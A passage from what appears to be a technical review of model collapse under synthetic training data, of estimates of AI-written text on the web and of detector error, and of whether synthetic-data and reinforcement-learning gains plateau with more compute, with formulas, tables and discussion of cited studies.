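The accumulating models had more training data, which could have explained their advantage. The team therefore ran another version in which the synthetic stories replaced the old data but grew in number to match the accumulated set. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so both the amount of data and the presence of older data mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. The experiment shows that a chain of models can stay close to its starting data, whether or not people wrote that data.

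Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of data points added per round, and σ² the variance of the random noise in the data. The first fit, on real data, has an average error of

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Each fitted model then generates the data for the next round. If that data replaces everything before it, the error after n rounds is n × E₁. If the data accumulates, the error is

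E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. The squares arise because round i contributes only 1/i of the training data. Its noise moves the fitted weights by 1/i as much as it otherwise would, and the error depends on the square of that movement. If synthetic data replaces the old data but grows in quantity, the terms shrink only as 1/i, and their sum has no upper limit.

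| Round | Replace everything | Replace, with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first round's error. In the last column, adding unfiltered output from earlier fits does not cause this model to collapse, but the error in every later round is still larger than in round 1. By contrast, a hundred times as much real data would have cut the error to roughly a hundredth.

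The evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse is also weaker outside text. When the team trained image models called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. In an earlier experiment that the team cites, a different kind of image model, trained on much less data, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

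Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute as the data grows. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, added a third option, in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. They tested all three options on two statistical problems, including fitting Gaussians, and on further training of language models. Replacing the data led to collapse in every case. Training on all the accumulated data remained stable, even as the share of real data approached zero. Performance declined slowly with fixed-size samples.

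The fixed-size case is probably the closest to the situation of a developer with a limited budget. If each round adds as much synthetic data as there was original human text, the human text makes up only about 1% of the total after 100 rounds, and about 1% of a random sample. A developer can avoid this by always including the human text in the sample.

### How a small synthetic share can limit progress

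Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their analysis covers a single round of training on a mix in which a share p of the examples is synthetic. For a large dataset of n examples,

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, which falls towards zero as the dataset grows. In the second term, c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples is from the true rule. This term does not depend on n, so the error never falls below p²c².

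The floor follows from assuming that the synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent way, that their quality never improves, and that their share of the data stays fixed. If that share shrinks towards zero as real data arrives, the floor disappears. Giving the synthetic examples less weight removes it only if that weight also shrinks towards zero.

The error floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, which makes the 1% less alarming. With c² = 0.5, the floor is 0.5 for a fully synthetic dataset, 0.005 for one that is 10% synthetic, and 0.00005 for one that is 1% synthetic. With 100 inputs and σ² = 1, the sampling error would exceed the floor for 1% synthetic data until the dataset reached two million examples.

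The same formula shows when synthetic data is worth adding. Suppose a developer has only 1,000 real examples, which give an error of about 0.10. Adding 1,000 synthetic examples halves the sampling error to 0.05 but adds p²c², where p is one half. The total error falls to 0.075 if c² is 0.1, but rises to 0.175 if c² is 0.5. Synthetic data with small errors can help when real data is scarce, even though it would increase the error if real data were unlimited. This may be partly why Kang and colleagues' mixes of rewritten and web text did better than web text alone.

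The theory's predictions held up best in simple experiments. Small networks that recognise handwritten digits stopped improving as the synthetic share rose. The language test used GPT-2 models and machine-written children's stories. Synthetic stories slowed the models' improvement, and the team expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion. The largest model had only 204 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models.

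### One name for several problems

The two regression papers seem to contradict each other mainly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error keeps growing from round to round, so an error that levels off at 1.64 times the original doesn't count. Dohmatob and colleagues say a model collapses if more data stops improving it, which means an error that levels off is a sign of collapse.

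Gerstgrasser and colleagues found four meanings of "model collapse" in earlier work: error that keeps growing, output that shrinks to a few examples, output that becomes uniformly random, and the exaggeration of quirks that earlier models introduced. Schaeffer and colleagues later counted eight definitions, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

Some warnings sound stronger than their evidence because they use "collapse" loosely. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The first claim is true if "collapse" means that the model's error cannot fall below some small amount, but a reader may imagine output as degraded as the jackrabbit text. The second applies when models are repeatedly trained on model output and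 the original data has been lost. A developer who still has that data can discard the damaged model and train another.

### Whether a filter can stop it

So far, every model in the loop has trained on whatever its predecessor produced. Developers normally discard some of the output, which changes what the next model learns. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe a filter by the probability r that it accepts a given program. If a model writes program c with probability p(c), the next model trains on a distribution

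q(c) ∝ p(c) × r(c).

Suppose 20% of the programs a model writes are correct. A good set of tests might accept all of those and a tenth of the wrong ones, which would make 71% of the accepted programs correct. A compiler checks only whether code follows the rules of the language. If it accepts every correct program and 60% of the wrong ones, 29% of the accepted programs are correct. A reviewer that approves 95% of both correct and wrong programs leaves the share at 20%.

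Song and colleagues tested several filters on SantaCoder, a coding model with 1.1 billion parameters, and repeated some tests on three other families of coding models. In each round, the model generated a pool of programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the model was trained on those 5,000. One group of filters was independent of the model and checked whether code compiled or met fixed quality rules. Another group used the model to rate its own programs, based on either how predictable each program was to the model or its yes-or-no verdict.

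Every version scored lower on programming tests at the end than at the start. The independent filters kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Self-review could look good early on but lost its effect as the model got worse. In the clearest case, which the paper calls a rubber stamp, the model approved more and more of its own programs while fewer of them were correct.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind requires outside verification. Their results support the warning about self-review, but their outside filters, which checked compilation and style, did not produce stable training either. Such checks do not show that a program does what it should. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which also learned from its failures, kept improving over thousands of steps with checks on the result itself. A filter therefore seems to need independence, but it also has to test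 the ability the developer cares about.

Even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent the loss of rare cases, because it can remove wrong programs from the pool but can't add a correct approach that the model has stopped writing.

### What happens to language along the way

Guo and colleagues tested a filter on ordinary prose, using a theory from linguistics. When a language passes through a chain of learners, each learner remembers regular patterns better than exceptions, so the language becomes more regular. In laboratory experiments with people, the language stays expressive only if the learners also have to use it to communicate. Otherwise it becomes too simple to be useful.

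One experiment ran ten rounds with two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. One measure was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

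The early rise might have come from clearing up noise in the original human text. To check, the team started another chain with artificial text whose grammar was already completely regular. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

Keeping the best 70% of the passages prevented the fall, but keeping a random 70% did not. A larger model judged which passages were best, choosing those that gave clear answers to questions, did not contradict themselves and kept their meaning when summarised. A judge from an unrelated model family gave similar results, so the benefit probably wasn't just due to a shared preference for one style. However, the main judge had 13 billion parameters, and its selections may have brought in some ability that the smaller models lacked.

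A developer who stopped the unfiltered loop after three rounds might have concluded that it was improving the model. In the same experiment, rare variants disappeared before common ones, as expected from the sampling argument, and verbs became more regular in English, German and Turkish. An average score can miss these changes, especially if the test contains few rare words or constructions.

### A fault in the experiments themselves

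Some reports of very fast collapse may be due to small details in the code. In *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), two runs trained the same 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model on its own text for three rounds, with code that differed by one line. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in one run but ended at 0.95 in the other.

That line set the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses. To pick each token, vLLM, the software that ran the models, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and chooses the token with the largest result. Suppose "river" has a probability of 50% and its number is 1.0, while "harbour" has a probability of 10% and its number is 0.1. The results are 0.5 and 1.0, so the model writes "harbour".

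If a whole batch of requests shares one fixed seed, every text gets the same random draws at the same position, so "harbour" is chosen in many unrelated texts at once. Training on those texts might raise its probability to 30%. If the next round uses the same seed, the draws repeat, the result for "harbour" becomes 3.0, and it is chosen in even more texts. In four such runs, a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the samples after three rounds.

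Models lost variety only when requests shared a seed and that seed was reused in every round. In the two StableLM models tested both ways, changing the shared seed each round or giving each request its own seed kept variety close to its original level. Seven models from five families lost much of their variety with the repeated seed but kept it with separate seeds. Liu and Han also found that a published model-collapse experiment on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had used one seed for a whole batch, and much of its released data had the expected repetition.

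Shared seeds cannot explain Shumailov and colleagues' result, because they used beam search, which does not depend on random draws. Collapse also persisted when Liu and Han used separate seeds. Five of their eight models drifted slowly, in line with the theory of gradual error. The other three became incoherent within three rounds but still scored well on variety, because nonsensical text is rarely repetitive.

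### How much human data is enough

Adding fresh human data in every round should pull a model back towards the original distribution, but the amount required is uncertain. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier analysis underestimated the amount. That analysis measured the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. For example, two distributions over 10,000 outcomes, each spread evenly over a different half, do not overlap at all, but the distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues used a measure that gives such distributions the maximum possible distance, however many outcomes there are.

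With this measure, their proof of stability requires far more human data. For example, if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, the temperature is 1 and training introduces no error, the proof requires more than 20,000 human examples for each synthetic one.

This condition is enough to guarantee stability, but a model may be stable with much less. In the example, the equation that Marchi and colleagues use for the model's distribution θ reduces to

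dθ/dt = μ × (human distribution − θ),

where μ is the ratio of human to synthetic data. The solution approaches the human distribution for any μ above zero, and a larger μ only makes it faster. A lower temperature or errors in training would raise the amount needed, but the paper has no experiments that show by how much. Its result is a reason to distrust the earlier guarantee, and it gives developers no usable minimum.

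### Conditions and outcomes

| Condition | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each model trains only on the previous model's output | Rare cases disappear, then variety, and error grows | Shumailov and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues |
| The same, with more synthetic data each round | Error still grows, but more slowly | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| Each model trains on all real and synthetic data so far | Error stays bounded in regression and level in small language models, but rises slowly in some image models | Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues |
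| Data accumulates, but each model trains on a sample of fixed size | Slow decline | Kazdan and colleagues |
| A growing dataset has a fixed share of flawed synthetic data | Improvement stops at a floor in regression, and slows in small language models | Dohmatob and colleagues |
| Code has to compile or meet fixed quality rules | Programs still run, but fewer are correct | Song and colleagues |
| The model approves its own code | The filter gradually stops working | Song and colleagues |
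| A separate model selects prose that communicates clearly | Sentence structure holds up for ten rounds | Guo and colleagues |
| All requests share the same random draws in every round | Most models repeat the same phrases within three rounds | Liu and Han |
| Fresh human data arrives in every round | Stable in theory if there is enough, but the minimum is unknown | Marchi and colleagues |

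## Is AI-written text on the web already harming new models?

There is no clear evidence that AI-written text on the web is already harming new models, but the direct tests so far are small. Estimates of the share of English-language web pages that contained AI-written or AI-edited text in the summer of 2026 range from a tenth to a third. The share in a training set can be quite different, because developers use only part of what they crawl.

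### Where the best-known figures come from

The claim that 74% of new web pages contain AI text comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 English pages, one from each site, that its crawler first found in April 2025 (Law, 2025, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*). The detector classed 2.5% as purely AI, 25.8% as purely human and 71.7% as a mixture. Only about 14% to 18% of the pages were more than 70% AI-written, depending on how one reads the post's breakdown. Ahrefs gave no error rates for the detector, which it was about to release to customers.

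Counting every page that contains any AI text makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a detector checks 20 passages on each page and wrongly flags 2% of human passages. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about a third of pages written entirely by people.

The claim that AI writes over half of new articles comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published by the marketing agency Graphite in October 2025. Graphite took 43,000 English articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector Surfer attributed more than half of its text to AI. By this count, AI articles overtook human ones in November 2024. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) covered the same research and reported that the numbers of AI and human articles had stayed roughly equal since then.

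Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, which averages the results of three detectors over 55,400 articles. Its estimates are on average 3.3 percentage points lower than the earlier study's. The AI share was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026 and had been close to 50% for five quarters.

### Broader estimates

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to cover the whole web. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 between early 2023 and early 2025.

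*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation Pew Research Center, reported a much lower figure. It found significant signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive's dated copies of web pages and classified about 35% of English websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

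| Study | Sample | Detector | Date of pages | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, all languages | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | August 2026 | 24% written or edited (32.8% of English-only pages) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 10% written or substantially edited |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 35% written or substantially edited |
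| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Pangram v3 | Mid-2025 | 35% generated or assisted |
| Graphite | New English articles | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | Early 2026 | 49.9% mainly AI |
| Law | New English pages, one per site | Ahrefs' own | April 2025 | 74.2% with any AI text |

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. A crawl contains many pages from before ChatGPT, so AI's share of all pages is lower than its share of new ones. The 35% figure for dated pages is also uncertain, because only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

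AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new articles stays at 50%, because older pages written by humans make up less and less of the crawl. That alone would not explain why the rise has accelerated. Graphite counted only articles, and AI use may be growing faster on other pages, such as those of small businesses.

### How detector errors distort the figures

The share a detector reports depends on how much AI text it catches and how much human text it wrongly flags:

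reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Surfer flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT and correctly flagged 99.4% of test articles written by GPT-4o. Suppose 20 of 1,000 articles are AI-written. Surfer would flag all 20, along with about 41 of the 980 human articles, and report a share of 6.1%, three times the true figure. If 500 of the articles were AI-written, it would report 51.8%, close to the true 50%. False alarms therefore matter most when AI text is rare, although an error of under two points can still move a reported share from half to over half.

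Detectors can also make more errors on real web pages than in laboratory tests. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test passages. On pages crawled before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages in English and another language. These were almost certainly errors, because a stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. Open Pangram also caught just 36% of AI-written test passages in languages other than English.

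These errors do not explain why Pew's figure for English pages, 10%, is less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' 32.8%. Pew's version of the test flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72% of AI text, as Open Pangram did in one of Visokay and colleagues' English tests, the corrected share would be (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or about 13%. The two teams also used different cut-offs and prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other clutter and left out pages with under 500 characters of main text. Their second detector was little better than chance on web pages, so the 32.8% depends heavily on how well they corrected the first one's errors.

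### How much reaches a training set

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated that in August 2026 it appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% from the most-linked group. The share was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov. A developer that favours universities, government bodies and well-known publishers will therefore collect less AI text.

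Ordinary quality filters may do little to remove AI text, since it is usually fluent and tidy. Even machine-made nonsense can pass. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset contained a page of nonsense written by a tool for trapping web crawlers.

### Looking for harm directly

In 2024, Hugging Face looked for damage by training similar small models on web crawls from different years for its FineWeb dataset. Words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", had become more common in recent crawls, but models trained on those crawls did at least as well on benchmarks as models trained on older crawls.

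That result is reassuring only about the web at that time. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7% of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, about a quarter of the present share. Crawls also cover different sites, so better human-written pages could have hidden a small amount of harm from AI-written ones.

A cleaner test adds a known amount of AI text to a corpus and changes nothing else. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *SynthSentry*, training an existing model further on contaminated text. They found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination, but this is weak evidence about pretraining from scratch on trillions of tokens.

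Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant rise in factual errors as AI text became more common, but they compared only about three years of monthly samples, which could miss a modest change.

The style of web writing is changing too. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled in frequency. A model trained on these pages would probably pick up the same habits. Most benchmarks would not detect this because they measure whether answers are correct, not how varied the writing is.

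### What developers can do about it

The simplest precaution is to use only text collected before a cut-off date. Common Crawl's old snapshots are still available, and those from before late 2022 contain very little AI text. A model trained only on them would have no information about later events, so a developer would need some newer pages. Sorting a recent crawl by publication date works poorly because most pages do not give one.

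Filtering page by page removes much of the AI text but not all of it. Suppose that 328 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, and that a filter catches 72% of them. It removes 236 of those pages and leaves 92. With a false-positive rate of 4.5%, it also discards 30 human pages. The share of pages containing AI text falls from 33% to about 13%. On bilingual pages, the same filter would discard more than a quarter of the human text.

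Judging whole sites, as Microsoft AI did for its web corpus, should be more reliable than judging single pages, because flags on many pages are better evidence than a flag on one. But Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster on particular sites, probably because page templates set them off. A site written by people could have all its pages removed because of its template, which is a good reason to inspect sites by hand as well.

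Labelling text when someone creates it would avoid some of this guesswork. A model can add a watermark by slightly favouring certain tokens as it writes, which leaves a statistical pattern that a matching detector can find. A provenance record is a cryptographically signed statement of how a file was made. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to get around and suggest that verified records of human authorship may be needed. Such records would help only where publishers adopt them and would not identify AI text already on the web.

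### Screening a whole corpus

Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry, released in September 2026, to judge a large batch of text before a developer trains on it. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. AI text tends to have fewer rare phrases and to produce less disagreement. The program then compares the batch with human text from before generative AI:

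s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the batch's three measurements, μ contains their averages in human text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and whether they vary together. If the measurements were unrelated and the batch differed from the human averages by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When two measurements usually vary together, Σ keeps the formula from counting the same deviation twice.

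The researchers scored many clean samples and set the cut-off at the level that only 5%, or 1%, of them exceeded. A simpler method had produced four times as many false alarms as intended. The score ranked batches by how contaminated they were, and it worked almost as well on text from model families the researchers had held back. Legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive, so it needed separate cut-offs.

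All of these tests were small and in English, and the AI text came mostly from small open models, whose writing is probably easier to recognise than current leading models' writing. A high score also does not show which documents to remove. SynthSentry's remedy is to drop the worst-scoring parts of a corpus, but Myakala and colleagues warn that dropping more than the contaminated share risks losing good text.

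### Why web text differs from deliberate synthetic data

A developer that rewrites pages for training knows which model wrote the text, what the source said and how much of the mix is synthetic. It can test several proportions, as Kang and colleagues did, and discard bad batches. With AI text from the web, the developer knows none of this, and website owners determine the amount. A mistake that a popular model often makes may appear on thousands of pages in slightly different words, which makes it harder for deduplication to remove.

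The web still has human-written pages, and its AI-written pages come from many models, unlike the training data in the harshest collapse experiments. Dolezal and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether training on a mixture of models' output causes the same decline as training a model on its own output.

People also select and correct much of this text before they publish it. Someone may ask for several drafts, keep the best and fix its mistakes, which filters the model's output independently of the model. They can also add information. The least-linked sites in Visokay and colleagues' study include a dog-walking service in Louisville. If its owner asked a chatbot to write the website, the prices and opening hours would still come from the owner, and a model trained on the page could learn something new.

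Selection helps only if publishers select for quality, though. A publisher that wants search traffic may keep whatever attracts clicks, whether or not it is accurate. The lower AI share on well-linked sites could mean that their editors reject more AI text, or that the sites use AI less. We can't tell which from the prevalence figures, because most of them count a page that someone carefully revised with AI the same as one that nobody read before it went online.

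## Do the gains level off as more compute is spent?

Gains from a single training recipe usually shrink as developers use more compute, and some recipes seem to approach a maximum. But most published plateaus are extrapolated from much shorter runs, and changing the recipe has often raised the maximum. Compute is a more immediate limit, because each further gain can take several times as much as the last, even if performance never levels off.

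### Three curves that can look the same

In pretraining, loss usually follows the same form of power law that Cowsik and colleagues fitted to their self-play models, with C for compute:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Suppose the floor, E, is 1.5, the loss is now 2.0 and α is 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the loss above the floor, so the loss falls to 1.90, then 1.82, then 1.75. It keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts and never reaches 1.5.

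Scores in reinforcement learning have a natural upper limit, since no model can solve more than 100% of its problems. Researchers often describe them with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and M is the maximum. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A log-linear curve adds the same number of points every time compute grows tenfold, so it has no maximum. In the invented example below, a log-linear curve and a sigmoid that levels off at 60% agree for the first three rows.

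| GPU-hours | Sigmoid (%) | Log-linear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 61 |
| 1 million | 59 | 71 |
| 10 million | 60 | 82 |

A team that stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours could not tell which curve its results were following. The log-linear curve is the better of the two, but further gains on it soon become expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, going from 40% to 50% costs $18,000, while going from 71% to 82% costs $18 million. Another gain of that size would cost $180 million.

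Early reinforcement learning was at the low-compute end of such a curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 3.75 times the pretraining compute.

### Where the curves for synthetic text flatten

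The best-known plateau for synthetic data, at 300 billion tokens, comes from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The team's system, SynthLLM, selects web pages about mathematics, extracts concepts from them, and has models write questions that combine concepts from different pages, along with the answers. The team trained three pretrained Llama models on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or 4.5 billion tokens.

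They fitted the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, with

error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E,

where D is the number of synthetic tokens and D_l represents what the model had already learned about the subject in pretraining. Curves fitted to smaller datasets predicted the results at 4.5 billion tokens accurately. The team then extended them.

| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters (%) | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters (%) |
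|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| 10 billion | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| 50 billion | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| 300 billion | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| 1 trillion | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| 4 trillion | 84.4 | 83.2 |

The larger model is predicted to get close to its limit sooner, at about 1 trillion tokens compared with 4 trillion for the smaller one. But only the first row is a measurement, and 300 billion tokens is 67 times the largest dataset the team used. The predicted gains shrink gradually throughout, with no special change at 300 billion. The forecast also has the smaller model overtaking the larger one by 1 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that small errors in the fit dominate the forecast by then. The result covers only extra training in mathematics with one method of writing questions, so it is weak evidence of how much synthetic text a model can use in pretraining.

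A later experiment tested a forecast about pretraining at larger scale. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, also counted the compute needed to write the synthetic text, which earlier scaling laws had left out. They estimate the total as

6·N·D + 4·N_r·R·D.

N is again the size of the model being trained and D the number of training tokens. N_r is the size of the model that does the rewriting, and R is the share of the tokens that are rewritten. Producing a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriting model takes about 11 times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model on that token, but only 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. Rewriting therefore takes a smaller share of the total compute as the model being trained grows.

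The share of rewritten text that best helped models predict general web text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to a predicted 32% at 10²² operations. The team then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with that share, using 33 times as much compute as the largest run behind the forecast. Its error was 0.983 bits per byte, within 1.1% of the prediction, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on human text. The model trained with rewritten text also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that had done the rewriting, despite using about a tenth of the training compute.

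This is evidence against an early plateau. Roberts and colleagues contrast it with a 2026 scaling law, cited as Qin et al., that was fitted to models of up to 600 million parameters and projected that paraphrasing would stop helping beyond 7 billion. The result fits better with the work of Kang and colleagues, who extrapolated their curves from 3 billion to 400 billion parameters and found that a mix with one third rewritten text did better than one with two thirds. In the new forecast, the best share of rewritten text also levels off for general web text, at about 32%. For mathematics and code it reaches 100%, probably because the rewriting model had learned from better material on those subjects than the web pages contained.

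The compute budget for the 22-billion-parameter run allowed for only about 75 billion tokens, while leading developers train on tens of trillions. Rewriting also helped less when the team started from DCLM.

In another experiment, the team had only 5 billion tokens of human text and trained a model of the same size as the target model to rewrite them. With 47% rewritten text, the error of a 3-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 1.175 to 1.178, when compute increased from the equivalent of 21 passes over the human text to 24. With 71%, the error was lower at both points and still falling, so a developer who had tried only the 47% mix would have seen a plateau that more rewritten text removed.

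### Which changes raise the maximum in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate training changes that raise a model's maximum performance from those that only help it reach that maximum sooner. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. The team tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted a sigmoid curve to the results.

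Reducing rounding error had one of the largest effects on the estimated maximum performance. Because of rounding, the software that writes a model's attempts and the software that trains the model on them can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the estimated maximum from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 would mean that every attempt succeeds. A different formula for limiting each update, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. Letting the model continue writing attempts during training, instead of making each process wait for the other, mainly saved time.

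These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When the team combined its best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions had nearly the same maximum. In this combined recipe, the extra precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. Three repeats of the same run suggested a margin of error of 0.02 for the maximum, so small differences between recipes may be due to chance.

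The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, which is good evidence that such forecasts work over a doubling of compute, but not that they work over a hundredfold increase. The curve's maximum also applies only to one model practising one set of problems repeatedly. Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and still did better than the 8-billion-parameter model.

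Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 seems to show a different pattern, with roughly log-linear improvement in mathematics and programming over thousands of training steps. But during that training, the team switched to newer base models and raised the maximum length of an attempt in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts slow progress at first but raise the eventual maximum. Microsoft's results could therefore be a series of sigmoids, each with a higher maximum than the last, and its charts don't rule this out.

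Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the log-linear and sigmoid curves directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, with mixed results. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while a run that also included 5,000 coding problems flattened, in line with the sigmoid forecast. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics tests. They also showed mathematically that either curve can closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a good fit is weak evidence about what happens later.

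### Do longer tasks teach less?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning yields less information per unit of compute as tasks get longer. An attempt at a long task takes more compute, but at the end the model still learns only whether it passed. If a share p of attempts succeeds, a pass-or-fail grade carries

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and 0.47 when a tenth do. A model in pretraining, by contrast, gets a correct answer to compare with at every token.

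Microsoft AI limited attempts to 8,000 tokens early in training and 128,000 tokens later. A grade provides at most 1 bit of information about each attempt, so if attempts reached these limits, the maximum information per token would fall by a factor of 16. Microsoft AI's training for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) fits Ord's description, because a single grade covers all the steps.

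But the number of bits does not measure how useful they are. Much of the information in a web page concerns names and exact wording, while a failed test provides information about the ability the developer wants to improve. R1-Zero's large gains from a small share of its total compute are consistent with this. Developers can also get more information from each attempt by grading intermediate steps or using on-policy distillation.

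Models may not need to learn everything from long tasks either. Microsoft AI found that including mathematics, science and short programming problems in its agent training improved performance on software tasks with many steps. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect rising costs than a fixed limit. These experiments don't cover tasks that take days, where the costs he describes would be much larger.

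### The supply of problems and environments

More compute helps only if the model has suitable problems to practise on. Microsoft AI trained its model only on problems it solved in 10% to 80% of attempts, so more of the collection became too easy to use as the model improved. The company turned millions of documents into more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, but the hardest part of that collection contained only about 550,000.

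Some of the official answers were wrong. This is a particular danger with hard problems, because a strong model that is repeatedly marked wrong may be right. When its strongest model rarely matched the official answer, Microsoft AI showed a judge that answer and the model's most common one, without saying which was which, and dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer. This removes many errors, but it can also discard a correct problem when the model and the judge share a misconception.

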